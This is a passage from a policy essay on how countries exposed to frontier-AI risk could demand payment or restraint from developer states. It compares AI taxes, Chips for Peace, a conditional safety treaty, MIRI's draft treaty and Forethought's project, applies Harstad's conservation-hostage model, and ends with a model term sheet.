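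A tax could produce the same result without a negotiation. If a developer owed $6.3 trillion for every tenth of a percentage point of risk, it would make the first two cuts and pay the tax on the remaining risk. Faivre and Cen (2026) argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that a tax on AI can discourage harm, redistribute the gains and pay for oversight. They add that the US Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority, while most other laws need more votes in the Senate.

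Nobody can measure risk that precisely, so a real tax would have to fall on something like computing power, which is only loosely related to danger. Companies might also move to countries that don't charge it. The revenue would probably stay in the country that collected it. US Senator Mark Kelly's proposed AI fund, for instance, would support workers, infrastructure and environmental measures. Exposed countries would have to bargain for a share.

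### Proposals that tie benefits to safety

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) suggests a broader bargain than the windfall clause that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. The United States and its allies would form a group whose members commit to regulating their own frontier AI to prevent catastrophes, sharing its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and denying advanced chips to states that refuse the rules. The United States and its allies could enforce this because together they account for more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

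Under Chips for Peace, the countries that gain most from AI would pay, and poorer members would choose what they received, such as cash, cheaper access to models or computing reserved for them. O'Keefe describes these benefits as compensation for the burden of following the rules, not for the danger. But the payers would also accept limits on their own companies, so poorer members would get some restraint as well as payment. This brings the plan closer to the ideal bargain than most proposals.

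O'Keefe worries that a recipient could leave the group and keep the chips and models it had received, and so wants benefits that a departing member can't take with it. But recipients want benefits that the giver can't withdraw. Cash paid for past compliance would suit both sides.

The conditional AI safety treaty would cost developers less because they could continue until someone found a problem. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that government safety institutes audit every model trained with more than a set amount of computing. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, governments would have to pause the model's development. The treaty would need both the United States and China to join.

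The treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues lists no provision for paying anyone. They regard benefit sharing and trade as the most promising incentives for countries to join, but leave the details open. As drafted, the treaty would lower an exposed country's risk at no charge but would not compensate it for the risk that remained. The treaty also depends on tests that are still immature. Britain's AI Security Institute, which runs such tests, has said they cannot certify a system as safe.

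The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wants to stop the most dangerous AI work. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. People could keep using existing AI. Anyone who owns more than 16 top chips (16 were worth about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to move them to monitored sites. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the United States and China would at first be the only members of the council that runs the agreement, and each would have a veto.

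To encourage other countries to join, the MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, suggests offering them computing for socially useful purposes, giving poorer members technical help and paying part of their costs. Countries that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips and could not sell AI services to members. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, it could face sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military attack. These payments would buy a poor country's help in stopping dangerous AI, rather than its tolerance of the danger. But the country would have no vote if Washington and Beijing later agreed to raise the limits.

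A fourth plan comes closer to buying acquiescence. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a single project to build AI that matches people in all areas, in which the United States would hold 52% of the votes. Members would invest in the project and ban frontier training outside it. Non-members "in good standing" would receive shares and other benefits, while the rest would lose all AI-related trade. The project might be safer than a race, but it would still build the technology that non-members fear.

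| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | What the payment buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Countries that gain most from AI | Poorer members | Acceptance of safety rules and chip controls |
| Conditional treaty | Nobody, as drafted | Nobody, as drafted | Nothing, though all members accept audits and pauses |
| MIRI's draft | The United States, China and other rich members | Poorer members | Help in halting more powerful AI |
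| Forethought's project | The project's members | Non-members in good standing | Cooperation with a single project |

Governments are not close to adopting any of these. MIRI itself says the political will for its draft doesn't exist. Interest in restraint has grown, though. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made commitments as part of a proposed slowdown (Atlantic Council, *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity*, 2026). Later that month the United States and China agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel, according to a Reuters report carried by Slashdot (*China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI*, 2026). In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (2026), Campbell considers a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but sees an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous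 risks. Exposed countries are not part of these talks, so they would do well to send their conditions to both governments before the two agree on terms.

### Whether paying for restraint rewards danger

People have a reason to start doing something if they know others will pay them to stop. *The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (Harstad 2013) studies a related problem with tropical forests. The owner of a forest would gain by cutting it down, but a foreign buyer would lose even more, so both could gain from a deal. However, the buyer only wants the forest to stay standing, and has no reason to pay if the owner will leave it alone anyway. If the owner is certain to cut it soon, the buyer will hurry to pay. But an owner who expects to be paid soon will wait for the money instead of cutting, and then the buyer no longer needs to hurry.

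Neither side can therefore settle on a fixed plan, so in Harstad's model each leaves its decision partly to chance. Suppose cutting the forest is worth 40 to the owner, the buyer's price is 60, and money that arrives a year late is worth 10% less. The owner will wait only if the buyer has at least a 22% chance of paying each year. If the owner builds a road that raises the value of cutting to 50, that chance has to rise to 56%. The owner thus gains by making destruction more profitable, but not by making the forest more valuable to the buyer.

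Waiting can also end badly. Harstad mentions villagers in the Solomon Islands who agreed to protect dolphins in return for money from a conservation group. They received little of it and killed as many as 900 dolphins.

If exposed countries paid AI companies for their lost profits, a company could likewise raise its price by planning a larger and riskier project. A government with no frontier AI might start a programme in order to be paid to stop it. Harstad's buyers delay because the forest is still standing, but frontier AI companies are not holding back while they wait for an offer. Exposed countries therefore have less to gain from delay, though paying for restraint would still create an incentive to threaten new harm.

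Exposed countries can reduce that incentive by paying only the cost of specific safety measures, as the ozone fund did when it paid for factories to change their equipment. They can also limit payments to projects that existed before a set date, and rely on chip controls to deal with newcomers. Renting restraint is probably better than buying it. Harstad (2016), the published version of the model, finds that renting works better when the owner has a lot to gain from cutting and the buyer would find the forest expensive to guard, and both conditions fit AI.

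### Who can afford restraint and who can check it

Poor countries can't outbid investors to buy restraint from AI companies. At its listing price, Anthropic alone was worth about three times Bangladesh's yearly income, and Bangladesh would also have to pay Anthropic's rivals for restraint.

Richer exposed countries could pay much more. If every country outside the two developer states contributed 0.1% of its income, the total would be $63 billion a year. To prevent free riding, the contributions should take effect only when enough countries have pledged.

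Exposed countries also don't have to cover the whole cost of restraint, because restraint protects the developer's own people too. At the value per life that Jones uses, a 1% risk costs Americans about $34 trillion, more than a year of their national income. If the US government acted on that figure, it would adopt many precautions without payment from anyone. A poor country could then concentrate on precautions that are worth taking only when foreigners' lives are counted too. Instead of money, it could offer its vote at the UN, licences for data centres, or its claim to compensation.

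Verification is a harder problem. Inspectors can find large groups of chips, because only a few companies make the necessary parts and data centres use a lot of electricity. They would have much more trouble detecting better algorithms. MIRI cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, after five years a developer could match today's results with less than half a percent of the computing, and a limit on computing alone would no longer restrain it.

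MIRI also proposes restricting some research. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Restrictions enforced this way might slow secret research, but they are much more intrusive than counting chips, and nobody knows how much the interviews would miss. An exposed country should pay only for steps that inspectors can confirm, and treat a promise about secret research as worth little. Most poor countries also have no inspectors of their own. Under MIRI's draft, any member could ask for an inspection at short notice, but the United States and China would have to approve it.

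Some governments will prefer growth to caution, and for a poor country that can be a reasonable choice. How much growth a country would give up by being cautious depends on what developers would have to stop. MIRI's draft would allow existing AI, which many clinics and schools in poor countries have barely begun to use. The conditional treaty would stop only projects that failed an audit.

Suppose, as before, that a three-year delay would cost Bangladesh about $59 billion in lost income. At the middle estimate of its bill, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.12 percentage points. A government that expected AI to save many lives soon would need a larger cut. Governments have given up growth for safety before. Jones notes that American output fell by nearly 4% when people and governments responded to Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of those it threatened,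 though few people think the response was ideal.

### A model term sheet

The terms below are for a country that has received an offer from a developer state. "Evidence" means earlier deals, events or experiments support the term. "Judgment" means the term rests mainly on theory or guesses about AI.

| Purpose | Term | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Demand in advance | Payment before each year of risk, in cash or in shares the country can sell | Evidence: the United States cancelled climate pledges before paying them |
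| Demand in advance | A fixed sum in grants, on top of existing aid | Evidence: about 70% of public climate finance was loans |
| Demand in advance | At least the bill for the stated risk, recalculated every year | Judgment: the method is standard, but the risk is a guess |
| Demand in advance | Sight of other countries' deals, and terms as good as the best of them | Evidence: sellers in experiments exploited buyers by offering them different terms |
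| Safety condition | Outside tests before each major release, and a pause if they find serious danger | Judgment: tests can't yet show that a system is safe |
| Safety condition | A limit on the size of training runs, and a new agreement before the developer exceeds it | Judgment: computing is measurable but tracks danger loosely |
| Safety condition | A right to request inspections and see the results | Judgment: the chemical weapons treaty allows such requests, but AI is harder to inspect |
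| Safety condition | Yearly payments for any restraint the country helps to buy, after inspectors confirm each step | Evidence: China closed its CFC factories under a similar arrangement |
| Never sign away | Claims for harm that the agreement does not name | Evidence: the Marshall Islands gave up future claims before anyone knew the damage |
| Never sign away | Citizens' own right to sue | Evidence: American courts dismissed the islanders' cases after their government settled |
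| Never sign away | The freedom to criticise the developer, seek a legal opinion through the UN or join a safety treaty | Judgment: these are most poor countries' main sources of influence |
| Never sign away | The freedom to use other suppliers | Evidence: the United States cut foreigners off from two models in June 2026 |

A small country is unlikely to get all of this. If it must compromise, it should accept a smaller payment before giving up future claims or its freedom to support a safety treaty, because it can renegotiate the payment next year but may never recover those rights.

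A country should refuse to sign when signing would add more risk than the payment covers. At the middle estimate, each extra 0.01 percentage points of extinction risk costs Bangladesh $4.9 billion, so a data-centre deal that brought it $2 billion would be a loss if it raised the risk by more than 0.004 points. Nobody can measure a change that small, so the government would have to judge whether the project made a dangerous system noticeably more likely. It should also refuse if most of the money depends on the developer's success and nothing secures the promise to pay, or if it can join other countries in stopping a project that would do more harm than good. Above some level of risk, no payment is enough, and the government should refuse any offer. For a fast-growing Bangladesh, that level is roughly 10%, though this figure rests on judgment.

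A country can also lose by refusing payment. If a developer will go ahead whatever the country does, and offers it money for power lines without asking it to give up any rights or add to the danger, refusing makes nobody safer. The country should take the money, state in writing that it has not consented to the risk, and keep pressing for restraint.
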